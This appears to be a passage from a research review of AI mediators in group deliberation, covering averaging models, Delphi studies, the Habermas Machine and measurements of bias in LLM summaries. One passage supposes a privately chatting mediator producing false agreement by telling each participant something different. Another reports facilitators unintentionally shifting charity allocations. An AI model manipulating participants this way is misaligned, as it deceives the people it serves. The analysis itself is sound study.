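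The drop in reliance from 37% to 26% also gives a rough estimate of anchoring, the weight people keep on their original answer. Suppose a typical person starts at a distance of 1 from their neighbours' average, and the average stays still. After the first revision, the distance is 0.63. With the same reliance and no anchoring, it would next fall to 0.63 × 0.63 = 0.397, but with the observed 26% reliance it falls only to 0.63 × 0.74 = 0.466. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, the difference of 0.069 is the pull back towards the original answer. This pull equals the anchoring λ times the 0.37 the person has already moved, so λ is about 0.19.

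If people behaved this way, they would keep about a third of their initial distance from the average, however long the process went on. Under the earlier formulas, a leaning mediator's leaning would then make up about 25% of the final statement at a fidelity of 0.9.

But the estimate rests on two averages, and a simpler possible explanation for them is that many participants adjusted once and then considered the matter closed or became bored. Among people whose answers fit the averaging rule, the share who did not change their answer rose from 19% in the first revision to 35% in the second, which accounts for roughly two thirds of the drop in reliance. Steady anchoring and early stopping would produce similar results after two revisions but different results by a tenth. An organiser running a longer process could tell them apart by introducing new evidence late, since anchored people would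 still respond to it and people who had stopped would not.

### The Delphi method

The closest precedent for mediated deliberation is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Panellists make anonymous forecasts over several rounds, with summaries between rounds, and the average of their last answers becomes the group's forecast. Rowe and Wright (2001) explain in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* that in the classical version, the panel also helps define the questions, and panellists with unusual estimates give their reasons. Laboratory studies often drop these parts and use students instead of experts, so they may underestimate what the full method can do.

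Rowe and Wright count 12 studies in which Delphi panels beat the plain average of independent or first-round answers, two in which they did worse and two with no substantial difference. Only five of the 12 found a significant increase in accuracy, and two of those five may describe the same data. In the other seven, Delphi panels did better more often than not, or only under certain conditions. Compared with ordinary meetings, Delphi panels did better in five studies and worse in one. These counts don't show how much accuracy improved.

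Panellists' answers generally converge whether or not they improve, so convergence alone doesn't show whether people learned or conformed. It is more informative to compare panellists with people who answer repeatedly without feedback. In the studies of this kind that Rowe and Wright review, feedback was unnecessary or even harmful, which would mean that panels improve mainly because their members think again. The experiment by Becker and colleagues suggests that feedback does help, since individual error fell by 23% in decentralised networks and by 3% in the control groups. For simple numerical estimates, their result deserves more weight because they randomly assigned a large number of people to the conditions.

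The content of the feedback also matters. In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright gave some panellists the group's means and medians, some the other panellists' reasons without any averages, and some no feedback. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts the least, but their changes tended to make them more accurate, and they improved the most overall. The larger changes in the other two groups did not tend to be in the right direction. Rowe and Wright conclude that people change their forecasts more under pressure to fit in than in response to information, but that information leads to more useful changes.

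Anonymity reduces that pressure. Becker describes a 1955 version of Asch's conformity experiment in which Deutsch and Gerard compared participants who could see each other with participants who exchanged answers anonymously. The anonymous participants still conformed, but significantly less.

Convergence is also more likely to improve accuracy when the panel knows the subject. Jolson and Rossow asked staff of a computing company and naval personnel to estimate facts from inside and outside their own fields. Over the rounds, the panels became more accurate on questions in their fields and less accurate on the others. People with no basis for their first answer have no reason to defend it, so they move towards the average of other people's guesses. On a public question where most participants start without a view, a narrowing range of answers may reflect little more than this movement towards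 the average.

Most of the benefit seems to come in the early rounds. One study that Rowe and Wright discuss found improvement up to the fourth round, and another found improvement up to the third and then a decline. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, groups of six guessed proportions over three rounds. On a scale from 0 to 100, their median error was 11.9 at first, 10.0 after one exchange and 9.8 after two. Rowe and Wright recommend about three rounds, stopping once the answers are stable, and warn against adding rounds to force agreement when panellists have good reasons to disagree.

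### From a number to a text

These results apply most directly to a mediator that reports a number. Such a mediator may not need to show every estimate, since Jayles and colleagues found that people's accuracy improved by a similar amount whether they saw all the other estimates or only the average.

A written summary hides how a mediator combined participants' estimates. Twelve participants might give estimates of a project's cost that range from one million to a billion. If the mediator writes "participants expect the cost to be substantial, at around 90 million", it has chosen a kind of average, and in the Zurich data such a choice can change the figure twentyfold. Participants who read the sentence cannot tell whether the figure reflects the typical view or one extreme guess. Showing the median and range beside the text would solve this for quantities, but not for arguments.

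Text can also carry reasons, which Delphi panellists used better than averages. But those panellists read reasons that other panellists had written. An AI mediator selects the reasons and puts them in its own words, as human facilitators do when they summarise a panel's comments. Speed and Metwally (2025), in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, point out that the facilitator's framing influences how views come back to the panel. (In their own study a human was the facilitator and the AI answered the same questions as the experts. They measured its agreement with experts, not its accuracy.)

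Richer communication between people has not clearly helped either. Some Delphi variants let panellists discuss the feedback before answering again. Rowe and Wright cite six comparisons of these variants with the standard method. Two favoured discussion, one favoured the standard method and three found no notable difference. Rowe and Wright suspect that discussion gives too much weight to the most vocal or eloquent panellists, and in a mediated deliberation the mediator may be more eloquent than any of the participants.

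Persuasive writing could also weaken the mechanism that made the decentralised groups more accurate. Their mean improved because people with good answers changed them less than people with bad ones did. A number alone allows this because it contains no argument that could talk a well-informed person out of their view. The advantage would disappear if a fluent statement moved everybody equally, because the group would converge on the mediator's average, but it would grow if the statement mainly moved people who had no good reasons for their answers. The experiments with numbers cannot show which happens.

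The incentives also differ. Participants in Zurich and in the online networks earned money for accuracy and had no stake in the answer, whereas many people care about immigration or taxes and may resist a statement for reasons unrelated to what they know. Lorenz and colleagues expect herding to be stronger on questions of attitude, where there is no correct answer to limit it. An organiser can still use the method of these experiments by adding a few factual questions whose answers are established but not widely known, and by having some participants revise their answers without seeing the mediator's statement. If the answers of participants who read the statement converge but get no closer to the truth than the answers of those who didn't, there is little reason to treat the readers' agreement on the remaining questions as a sign of learning.

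## Experiments with an AI mediator and human groups

Experiments with numerical feedback don't test written statements, which are an AI mediator's main product. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that used 5,734 participants in the United Kingdom to train and test the Habermas Machine, which writes such statements. The questions were political, such as whether to privatise the National Health Service, so the experiments can show whether opinions converged and whose opinions the statements reflected, but not whether anybody got closer to the truth.

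### The protocol and its controls

Participants worked in groups of about five and spent roughly an hour on three questions. They first rated their position on each question on a seven-point scale. For each question, they then had five minutes to write a private opinion, which averaged 65 words. The machine held several of its simulated elections, each among 16 drafts. The participants ranked the winning statements themselves, and each wrote a private critique of the top-ranked one. The machine used the opinions, the critiques and that statement to write revised statements, which the participants also ranked. They knew that an algorithm had written the statements. They rated their positions again only after finishing all three questions.

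In the averaging models, people submit a revised opinion in the second round, but in this procedure they submitted objections. The data also cannot distinguish low reliance from anchoring, because that takes at least two revisions and the team measured positions only twice.

Further experiments tested other explanations for the machine's success. In 75 groups, a sixth member acted as mediator, with some training and a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer (126 words on average, against 105), but people still endorsed them more strongly after the team controlled for length. A separate panel of 155 outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly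 or included the minority's view. The machine therefore had an advantage over these amateur mediators in writing, but not clearly in representing the group's opinions.

Participants preferred the revised statement to the first one in 64% to 68% of cases. People may simply like a text more after working on it. To test this, everyone in another 50 groups wrote critiques, but some of the revised statements came from a version of the machine that was not given the critiques. Participants ranked the statements that used the critiques higher, which shows that the critiques improved the text.

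### How much opinions converged

Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the difference between the percentages of a group on each side of a question. A group split four to one scores 60 points, and a unanimous group scores 100.

| Participants | Change in agreement (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment, first cohort | +8.6 | 1.9 |
| Main experiment, second cohort | +9.3 | 1.5 |
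| Main experiment, third cohort | +5.9 | 1.9 |
| Read one another's opinions, no mediator | −0.5 | 1 |

The share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6% in the first cohort. Members of the 75 groups in the last row read and rated each other's opinions instead of group statements, and their agreement did not change.

The comparison with unmediated groups is the study's best evidence that mediation matters, though those groups also wrote no critiques. Groups with human mediators wrote no critiques either, yet an exploratory analysis found that they converged similarly in rounds where the human's statement won. A good common statement may therefore be enough to produce convergence, whether a person or an AI writes it. The DeGroot rule does not predict this, because it treats reading four opinions and reading their average as equivalent. Jayles and colleagues had already found that, for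 numerical estimates, people give more weight to an average than to the separate estimates behind it.

The agreement score depends only on which side of neutral each person is on. Suppose five people are at 0.35, 0.45, 0.55, 0.6 and 0.7, with 0.5 as neutral. If everyone moves up by 0.2, the group goes from a three-to-two split to unanimity, even though its members are as far apart as before. The more strongly people endorsed the final statement, the more their later positions depended on what the other members had thought at the start, which is better evidence of a pull towards the group than a rise in the agreement score.

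Participants' own reports suggest that their views moved only modestly toward the group's. In 60.3% of rounds they said their view had not changed, in 30.1% that it had moved closer to the group's, and in 4.6% that it had moved in some other way. Yet in two thirds of rounds they chose the final group statement over their original opinion when asked which better expressed their current view. Many people therefore adopted the group statement without noticing any change in their position.

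If the people who reported moving went halfway to the statement, the average reliance for a whole deliberation would be about 15%. Participants in Becker and colleagues' networks moved 37% in a single revision. Political opinions may be harder to move than guesses about calories, although people can also miss small changes in their own views.

The 60% figure could mean that three in every five members never change their position, or that every member keeps their position on three questions in five. In a long process with an averaging mediator, the members who never move would end up with all the influence in the first case, while influence could stay equal in the second. Each participant answered three questions, so analysing individual records could help distinguish the two cases.

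Other experiments also give reason to doubt that people move far towards an AI. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) reports on one-to-one conversations between people and chatbots that started far apart on an issue. People's positions changed by 0.12 points more on a five-point scale than those of a control group that only read static statements, a difference indistinguishable from zero. The gap between people and chatbots roughly halved, mostly because the chatbots' positions changed by 1.2 points. A mediator that talks to each participant privately could produce the same appearance of agreement by telling each of them something different. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), where AI agents took part as members, people were less willing to adopt a partner's wording if they judged the partner to be an AI. This reluctance was weaker in groups with many agents.

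### Whose opinions the statements reflected

To measure influence, Tessler and colleagues turned every opinion and statement into a list of 768 numbers with a sentence encoder, a program that gives texts with similar meanings similar numbers. They did the same for a plain "yes" and a plain "no" to each question and drew a line between the two. A text's position score is where it falls along this line. They then found the weights on the members' scores that best reproduced the score of the group's statement, and added up the weights of the minority members.

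The minority made up 29% of the group on average. Its weight was 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36, with a standard error of 0.03, in the revised ones. Per person, a minority member counted about 38% more than other members in the revised statement, though allowing for sampling error, the figure could be anywhere from about 5% to nearly 80%. The likely reason is that the first statement suited the majority, so most of the objections came from the minority, and a critique stage gives extra weight to whoever is dissatisfied. Because there was only one revision, nobody knows whether the minority's weight would keep growing, level off or fall once the majority began to object.

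These are the most direct measurements of mediator weights in a live deliberation, but they rely on imprecise position scores, which explained only 41% of the variance in the positions people stated on the seven-point scale. Because the weights have to add up to one, random error in the scores pulls the estimates towards equal shares. Suppose that 41% of the variation in the scores is real and the rest is noise. A mediator that gave 80% of the weight to one of two people, whose positions vary independently, would then appear to give that person only about 62%. A measured weight of exactly 0.29 is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and the extra weight after the critiques may be larger than 0.36 suggests.

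The method also has no separate term for the mediator's own opinion. If 71% of a group is at 1 and 29% is at 0, equal weighting puts the statement at 0.71. A mediator that pulled this a third of the way towards the neutral point, 0.5, would write a statement at 0.64, which is also where a minority weight of 0.36 would put it. A constant tendency to write moderate statements should have shown up in the first drafts too, so the critiques remain the better explanation. But the critiques could also have made the mediator write more cautiously.

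For the same reason, the finding that 96% of the statements lay within the range of the group members' opinions is weak evidence that the mediator has no leaning of its own. The finding agrees with the averaging models and rules out a mediator that regularly takes positions more extreme than anyone in the group. But a mediator with a moderate leaning would easily pass this test, because its leaning is usually inside the range.

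*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes measuring influence more directly by removing one person's contribution, generating the text again and seeing what changes. This measures influence on the whole text, including its arguments, and doesn't require a yes-or-no axis.

### Why people moved towards the majority

Although the revised statements gave the minority extra weight, participants moved toward the majority position more often than toward the minority one. Among rounds that started with a disagreement, the majority grew in 29% to 32% and the minority in 20% to 26%, depending on the cohort.

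Averaging can explain some of this, because a statement at 0.64 is still on the majority's side of neutral. People from the minority who move towards it may cross neutral, while people from the majority who move towards it stay on their own side. But averaging with equal reliance cannot explain why the average position rating also shifted towards the majority's view. Suppose everyone in the group with 71% at 1 and 29% at 0 moves a fraction β of the way towards 0.64. The minority rises by 0.64β and the majority falls by 0.36β, so the group's average falls by 0.07β, slightly towards the minority. Chance variation in people's ratings would also push the average towards the minority, because some groups have a majority on one side only by chance.

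Under the averaging rule, the average moves towards the majority only if the minority's reliance is more than 1.38 times the majority's. This threshold follows from the ratio α/β and matches the 38% by which the mediator favoured each minority member. Minority members may have relied on the statement more because they learned from it that they were outnumbered. Or majority members may have become more convinced after reading a well-written version of their own case, which no averaging rule allows. The published averages fit both explanations. In either case, an organiser who looked only at the weights in the text would misjudge who gained from the process.

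### Testing for a leaning

Tessler and colleagues also held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people, whom the non-profit Sortition Foundation recruited to represent the UK population. All the groups discussed the same nine questions over three weekly sessions. On several questions, opinion moved in the same direction across the assembly.

| Proposal | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
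| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% |

The first two shifts were statistically strong and the other three marginal. Opinions on Brexit did not change.

If everyone had equal influence within their group, averaging would leave the whole assembly's average opinion unchanged, so something else must have moved it. One side may have had better arguments, as Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher the machine is named after, would have hoped. One side may have been harder to persuade, or the mediator may have favored one side.

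To test the last possibility, the team calculated how many of each group's statements fell on the "agree" side of its median opinion, and checked whether groups with more such statements had more members who switched to agreement. The estimated effect was 0.11 (standard error 0.07, p = 0.15). A similar test in the main experiment, for statements on the majority's side, gave 0.058 with the same standard error. Tessler and colleagues concluded that biases in the AI did not cause the shifts.

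That conclusion is stronger than the evidence allows. The 95% confidence interval for the assembly runs from about −0.03 to 0.25. If the effect were at the top of that interval, and all the statements on a question fell on the "agree" side when an even-handed mediator would have put half of them there, an extra 12% of people would switch to agreement, as many as on asylum. A test with this standard error has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect only if the effect is about 0.2 or larger. It would miss a true effect of 0.11 about two times in three.

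The measure of bias has problems too. It records only which side of the median a statement is on, not how far away it is, and noise in the position scores tends to hide real relationships. It can also count fair statements as biased, because a group's plain average may be well above its median.

The assembly became more liberal on asylum and prisons but also keener on national pride, which is some indirect evidence against a simple political slant. A mediator could still lean in a different direction on each question. Testing it on opinions with known positions, as suggested earlier for averaging mediators, would tell us more than these regressions can, but testers would have to repeat the test for each new model. The Habermas Machine was a specially trained version of Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, and its successors may lean differently.

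### Whether agreement is the right aim

Some critics object to the goal of the experiments more than to the measurements. *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* (Volpe, 2025) argues that a system that generates consensus raises problems about the nature of the agreement, moral inclusivity and people's practical autonomy. In Zaghouani's account of the argument, Habermas treats consensus as a precondition of the right kind of discussion, not as its purpose. People who argue in good faith must be open to agreeing, but the discussion has not failed if they don't agree.

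Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, develops the same point and notes that Habermas himself called consensus "unattainable" in 2022. On this view, the machine is built as if deliberation must end in agreement, when a group might do better to discover that its positions are irreconcilable. Participants also do very little. They write two short texts and evaluate two sets of statements, always alone, and never have to defend a view to someone who rejects it. The designers also chose the questions, generating them with a language model and removing any that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments.

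Henrik Skaug Sætra, a philosopher of technology, adds in BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* that the study did not measure whether participants came to trust or respect one another. Sætra also worries that people will examine a statement less critically if they believe a machine is neutral.

In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues reply that the machine looks for common ground, which they define as propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing them deeply. A group statement can record where members agree and where they disagree, which can set the agenda for a vote or a negotiation. They add that people can accept a result they dislike because the process was fair, and that participants are free to reject the statements, which are proposals. They concede that a process in which people never meet largely lacks trust and empathy,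 and that this could matter later, when a policy needs cooperation. They also point to surveys in which participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view.

The reply answers the charge that the machine cannot end in disagreement well. The procedure stopped after one revision whatever people thought, and more than 60% of the groups in the first cohort were still not unanimous. The reply defends the team's measure of success less convincingly. If common ground requires only acceptance, nobody's position has to move, and an 8-point rise in agreement is a side effect that some organisers would rather avoid. Yet the 2024 paper presents reduced division as one of its main achievements. The machine also learned from people's rankings and ratings, so a frank statement of disagreement wins only if participants prefer it to a smoother compromise. Zaghouani would require every statement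 to include at least one minority critique and a line naming the remaining conflicts, and would let participants challenge individual clauses. That design has not been tested with real groups.

### Groups with a right answer to find

On a factual task, agreement is useful only if the group's answer is right, which researchers can check. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 groups of three a hiring problem with one correct solution. All the members saw the same four attributes of each of three candidates, and each member also saw two that the others did not. The best candidate was the one with the most exceptional attributes, but every member's own information favored someone else. Averaging their initial preferences would not have helped, so members had to exchange facts to find the best candidate.

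The AI in this experiment followed the group's chat and, when it judged that a message would help, summarised the discussion, encouraged a quiet member or argued for a neglected candidate. It did not write a group statement, and it was not given the candidates' attributes. In some groups it wrote to everybody, and in others it wrote to each member privately.

| Condition | Groups in which all three chose the right candidate |
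|---|---|
| No facilitator | 15 of 46 (33%) |
| Private messages | 26 of 46 (57%) |
| Messages to the whole group | 26 of 46 (57%) |

This is encouraging evidence that an AI can improve a group's answer without having an answer of its own. But a group counted as right only if it was unanimous, and facilitation also made unanimity much more likely, whichever candidate the group chose. If half of the groups without a facilitator were unanimous, the reported odds ratio of 4.11 for private messages would imply unanimity in about 80% of the groups that received them. Among unanimous groups, the share that were right would then have risen only from 65% to 70%. Much of the gain could therefore have come from more groups reaching agreement rather than from better reasoning.

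The transcripts give some support to both explanations. Groups with a shared facilitator mentioned 2.3 privately held facts about the best candidate on average, compared with 1.7 in groups without one. Groups with private messages averaged 1.9, which was not a significant increase, yet they were right just as often.

An earlier experiment, *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), found that groups shared 2.9 more facts with an AI facilitator than with no facilitator, and 2.5 more than with a human one. Córdova and colleagues note that the extra facts did not reliably lead to better decisions. They suggest their own facilitator did better because it also tried to prevent premature agreement. That would fit the theory, since a mediator that only speeds up convergence leaves a group less time to hear what its members know.

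### Facilitators that changed the result

None of these experiments deliberately gave a mediator different weights or a leaning. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, because it varied the facilitator's model and instructions. Its 879 participants, in groups of three, discussed for five minutes how to divide real money between three charities. In the larger of two studies, some discussions had no facilitator, some had one that mainly summarised, and some had one that looked for problems such as agreement without reasons.

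Facilitation did not significantly increase agreement, but the typical group already scored 91 out of 100 after its first discussion, which left little room for an increase. Facilitation did change where some of the money went. The Global Fund for Women received 3.8 percentage points less with the summarising facilitator than with none, and 5.5 points less with the other facilitator. Nobody had instructed either facilitator to favour or oppose any charity.

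Parisi and colleagues suggest, based on the transcripts, that facilitators tended to repeat the splits participants had proposed, including unusual ones, and that this made an outlier look like a serious option. In the averaging models, the repetition raises the mediator weight of whoever made the unusual proposal. This could happen without the facilitator having a leaning of its own, although the experiment can't exclude one. The analysis was exploratory, and with nine charities and two facilitators some differences would arise by chance. The reported p-value, below 0.001, would survive a correction for 18 comparisons, but it is understated if the test treated three people who had just negotiated with each other as independent.

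Participants preferred having a facilitator, often because they felt that it included everyone. But in the transcripts, members' speaking turns were about as unequal with a facilitator as without one, and people took slightly fewer turns when one was present (14 per discussion instead of 15). Participants also reported more trust in the process under the conditions in which facilitators shifted the allocations, so Sætra's worry about perceived neutrality looks reasonable. Satisfaction surveys, including those from the Habermas Machine experiments, are weak evidence that influence was equal.

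Longer processes remain rare. In Triantafyllopoulos and Kalles (2025), *From Divergence to Consensus*, pairs of students discussed questions about health, education and the environment, and a language model kept revising a proposal until both accepted it. Most pairs that agreed did so at the first proposal, but some needed four or five revisions. After a rejection, the model asked only the person who had refused for their reasons, so it received no new opinions from the other person. This design favors people who refuse, even if both students rely on the model equally. The pilot involved only 30 students and mainly measured how similar the accepted text was to people's first opinions. The results do not show whether the final proposals were closer to the views of those who had refused.

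A direct test of the theory would randomly assign groups to mediators with known weights or leanings, measure positions after every statement, and include some factual questions. It might not need many more participants than the studies above, because an experimenter could make the differences between mediators as large as ethics allowed, whereas the Habermas Machine analysis had to rely on accidental differences between statements. The experimenter could tell participants afterwards how the mediators differed.

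## Measurements of whose views survive an AI summary or edit

When people deliberate through an AI mediator, the result depends on the mediator's weights, its leaning and the participants' stubbornness together. A simpler kind of study leaves out the participants' reactions. Researchers give a language model a set of opinions, take a single summary or edit, and check how much of each opinion is left. This cannot show where opinions would settle over repeated rounds, but it should supply the mediator weights α, the leaning ν and the fidelity k, which the averaging models take as given.

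### Minority opinions in large summaries

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built the DeliberationBank dataset for *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* They collected 3,000 written opinions from people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions. Five questions had two sides, such as whether the government should accept more refugees, and five were open, such as how AI had changed people's lives. Five language models wrote 750 summaries from samples of these opinions. Then 4,500 new participants each wrote an opinion, read a summary on the same question and gave it four ratings from 1 to 5. One rating was for representativeness, meaning how well the summary reflected the participant's own perspective.

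Collecting human ratings for every model and every opinion would have been too expensive, so the team trained a small language model to predict them. This judge takes a question, one person's opinion and a summary, and outputs scores between 0 and 1. The team used it to compare 18 language models, whose average scores over all four ratings ranged only from 0.55 to 0.62. Scores rose as the number of opinions in the input grew from 10 to about 100, then levelled off.

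Zhu and colleagues used two definitions of a minority to test whether the summaries neglected minority views. For the first, they collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked the writers whether their view differed from that of most people in the country. They counted those who answered "yes" as the minority and grouped "no" and "not sure" together as the rest. For the second, they converted the opinions into lists of numbers, as in the Habermas Machine study, and selected those unusually far from the others. They applied this second definition to all ten original questions and repeated the comparison with randomly chosen subsets of the same size.

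The table shows how much lower the minority scored on representativeness. The last column converts the gaps from the judge's scale of 0 to 1 into points on the scale that people used, where the same range spans eight points.

| Minority | Questions | Gap in score | Gap in rating points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-identified | Tariff policy | up to 0.08 | up to 0.64 |
| Self-identified | How AI has changed your life | about 0.02 | about 0.16 |
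| Unusual opinions | All ten | 0.036 | 0.29 |
| Random subset | All ten | 0.001 | 0.01 |

The gap on tariffs is large enough to matter, since the worst and best possible ratings are only four points apart. Zhu and colleagues attribute it to the small number of self-identified minority members on that question, which makes them easier for a model to overlook. The random subsets rule out chance as the explanation for the gap between usual and unusual opinions.

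The first definition depends on people's judgments of what others think, which are often wrong. The survey question was also about the whole country, so someone could be in the minority nationally but in the majority among the 1,000 people whose opinions the model read. The second definition avoids this problem, but it could count someone as a minority for supporting the majority's side for an unusual reason.

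The judge adds further uncertainty. On ratings held out from training, its representativeness scores correlated at about 0.5 with people's own ratings. The general-purpose models the team tried as judges did worse, but a correlation of 0.5 still means the judge's scores explain only about a quarter of the variation. Random errors would largely cancel out over hundreds of opinions, but the judge might also systematically give unusual opinions low scores because its training data contained few like them. The human ratings could help check this, since everyone who rated a summary had also written an opinion.

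### Why a representativeness gap is not a mediator weight

Gaps like these can appear even if the mediator weights everybody equally, so they don't on their own show that the models give minority members a lower α. Suppose 80 of 100 people are at 1 and 20 are at 0. Equal weights put the summary at 0.8, which is 0.2 away from each member of the majority and 0.8 away from each member of the minority. Any measure of representativeness that falls with distance will give the minority a lower score. To remove the gap, the mediator would have to write a summary at 0.5, which means giving each minority member four times the weight of a majority member.

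The size of the gap doesn't settle the matter either, because nobody knows how steeply the score falls with distance. If it falls linearly, the following three summaries all produce a gap of 0.08 in this group.

| Position of the summary | Fall in score from one end of the scale to the other | Minority member's weight relative to a majority member's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 | 0.13 | 1 |
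| 0.6 | 0.40 | 2.67 |

The same gap could therefore come from a mediator that neglects the minority, treats it equally or strongly favours it. As with the Habermas Machine, a leaning adds to the ambiguity. A summary at 0.6 could also come from a mediator with equal weights, a fidelity of 0.75 and a leaning of 0.

Comparing the minority with random subsets does not solve this problem. A random fifth of the group contains about the same mix of opinions as the rest, so its gap is close to zero whatever the summary says. The minority's opinions are by definition far from most others, so they are probably also far from any summary that reflects most of the group. Their gap also varied only from 0.031 to 0.040 across the 18 models, which ranged from tiny ones to some of the most capable of 2025. We would expect this if much of the gap came from how the minority is defined rather than from how particular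 models write. A better comparison would be with a summary that people had carefully written to give everyone equal weight.

A written summary also differs from a point on a line because it can report several positions. Both sides might rate "Most participants expect tariffs to raise prices, but some think they will bring back factory jobs" as representative. Representativeness measures whether people can find their view in the text, while a mediator weight measures how far the text would shift if their view changed. A summary that always ended with the same sentence about "some who disagree" could score well on representativeness while giving those people almost no weight.

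To measure a weight directly, researchers have to change an opinion and observe how the summary changes. If the mediator averages opinions with some leaning, moving person j's opinion by an amount d moves the summary by kαⱼd. The leaning cancels because it is the same before and after. Repeating this for each person and dividing j's movement by the total also cancels k and d, leaving αⱼ. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a study of how language models evaluate sources, uses a similar calculation. It varies the sentiment of each of four sources independently, measures how much each one changes the model's output, and expresses one source's effect as a share of the total. One limitation, according to the paper, is that this share averages over cases in which the other sources agree with that source and cases in which they don't. If a person's opinion affects the summary less when they dissent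 than when they agree with the others, no single α describes their influence.

Changing one opinion would not be enough in a large deliberation. With 1,000 participants and equal weights, it would move the summary by at most 0.001, far less than the text is likely to vary between runs. Changing 50 opinions from 0 to 1 would move it by 0.045 at a fidelity of 0.9, which an organiser might be able to detect by averaging several runs. Making this change for 50 people from a group of interest, then separately for 50 others, and comparing the shifts would give the ratio of their weights. Tessler and colleagues' estimates for the Habermas Machine are closer to a weight than DeliberationBank's gaps are, because they compare positions, but they rely on differences that happened to arise between groups.

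### Speaking order, party and language

A mediator reads its input in some order, and language models often make poor use of material in the middle of a long text. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) tested how this affects speakers by having five language models summarise 1,242 speeches from 50 European Parliament debates in 2005 and 2006.

Ordinary measures of summary quality are unsuited to measuring whose views survive. In a small example, Cunningham and colleagues wrote a debate between three people about whether to spend money on doughnuts. On a widely used similarity measure, a summary that swapped two speakers' positions scored 0.72, while an accurate paraphrase scored 0.62. The team therefore had a separate model reconstruct each speaker's contribution from the summary alone, then compared the reconstruction with the original speech.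 With this method, the swapped summary scored 0.50 and the paraphrase 0.56. Three human experts checked a sample of the reconstructions and judged 96% of them correct.

The published regression coefficients let readers calculate the expected score at any point in a debate. The table compares summaries the models wrote directly from the full transcript with summaries they built up in stages.

| Model | Direct: start | Direct: middle | Direct: end | Staged: start | Staged: middle | Staged: end |
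|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

In direct summaries, the two Claude models strongly favoured people who spoke early, while the two small models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, favoured those who spoke at the end and left out many in the middle. GPT-5 covered speakers much more evenly. Telling the models to give equal attention to all speakers had no significant effect on the order bias. The instruction also made GPT-5's summaries less faithful, lowering the expected score in the middle of a debate from 0.42 to 0.28.

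In the staged method, the model first summarises each speech under fixed headings, such as the speaker's position, arguments and proposals. It then combines the summaries under each heading and merges the results into a single text. This method made the scores more equal in every model, partly by lowering those of the people who had done best. With Claude Haiku 4.5, scores for the start of the debate fell by 0.09, while scores for the middle rose by only 0.03.

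A shorter version, which merged the summaries of individual speeches in one step, did not work as well. With Phi-4, it raised the expected score at the end of a debate from 0.19 to 0.55 and left the middle at 0.08. The small models may have given more weight to later summaries, as they had to later speeches. Staging therefore seems to help only if each stage is easy enough for the model, and an organiser should test whether it works. The choice of model mattered more than the method, since people in the middle did better with GPT-5's direct summaries than with any other model's staged ones.

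Once the order bias was smaller, a political bias became visible. Phi-4's staged summaries represented left-of-centre parties better than others, and the Claude models showed a similar pattern. The difference was mainly in how much of a speech the summary included, with little sign that the models attributed false claims to the right. In the terms of the averaging models, this could be either a higher weight on one side or a leaning. It could also come from the speeches themselves, because the regression, as described, adjusts for speaking order but not for speech length or subject. A party whose members make short speeches with clear proposals is easier to summarise.

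Speakers of less widely used languages also scored lower, and staging did not help them, though this penalty was smaller than the effect of speaking order. The penalty was about as large when the models worked from the Parliament's official English translations, which is surprising if the models' language skills are to blame. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the official translations had already lost information, because translators often worked through a third language. Some of the penalty may also come from the measurement, because they compared each reconstruction with the speech in its original language, using a multilingual program that may be less reliable for, say, Estonian than for French.

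DeliberationBank, which first appeared in October 2025, seems to contradict the finding on order, but the paper is inconsistent on this point. Its introduction still lists order bias among the problems found. An appendix to the revised paper, however, reports a test in which two models, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-30B, each summarised the first 500 and then all 1,000 opinions on two questions. Representativeness did not rise or fall consistently with an opinion's place in the list, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that order is not a major source of bias in their setting. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, cite the paper as showing sensitivity to input order, even though Pei and Pentland also worked on DeliberationBank.

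The two studies can both be right, because they measure different things. In the parliamentary test, a summary has to name the speaker, and an ignored speaker scores near zero even if someone else made the same argument. In DeliberationBank, opinions are anonymous and short, and many of the 1,000 are likely to be similar. If the model skips the 500th, the summary may still represent that person well because it includes the 20th. Order may therefore strongly affect who gets credit but only weakly affect which common views appear. If the model skips a rare view, no similar opinion makes up for it, and the loss would hardly change an average over all the opinions at each position. The appendix also tested a close relative of GPT-5, the model with the least order bias in the parliamentary study.

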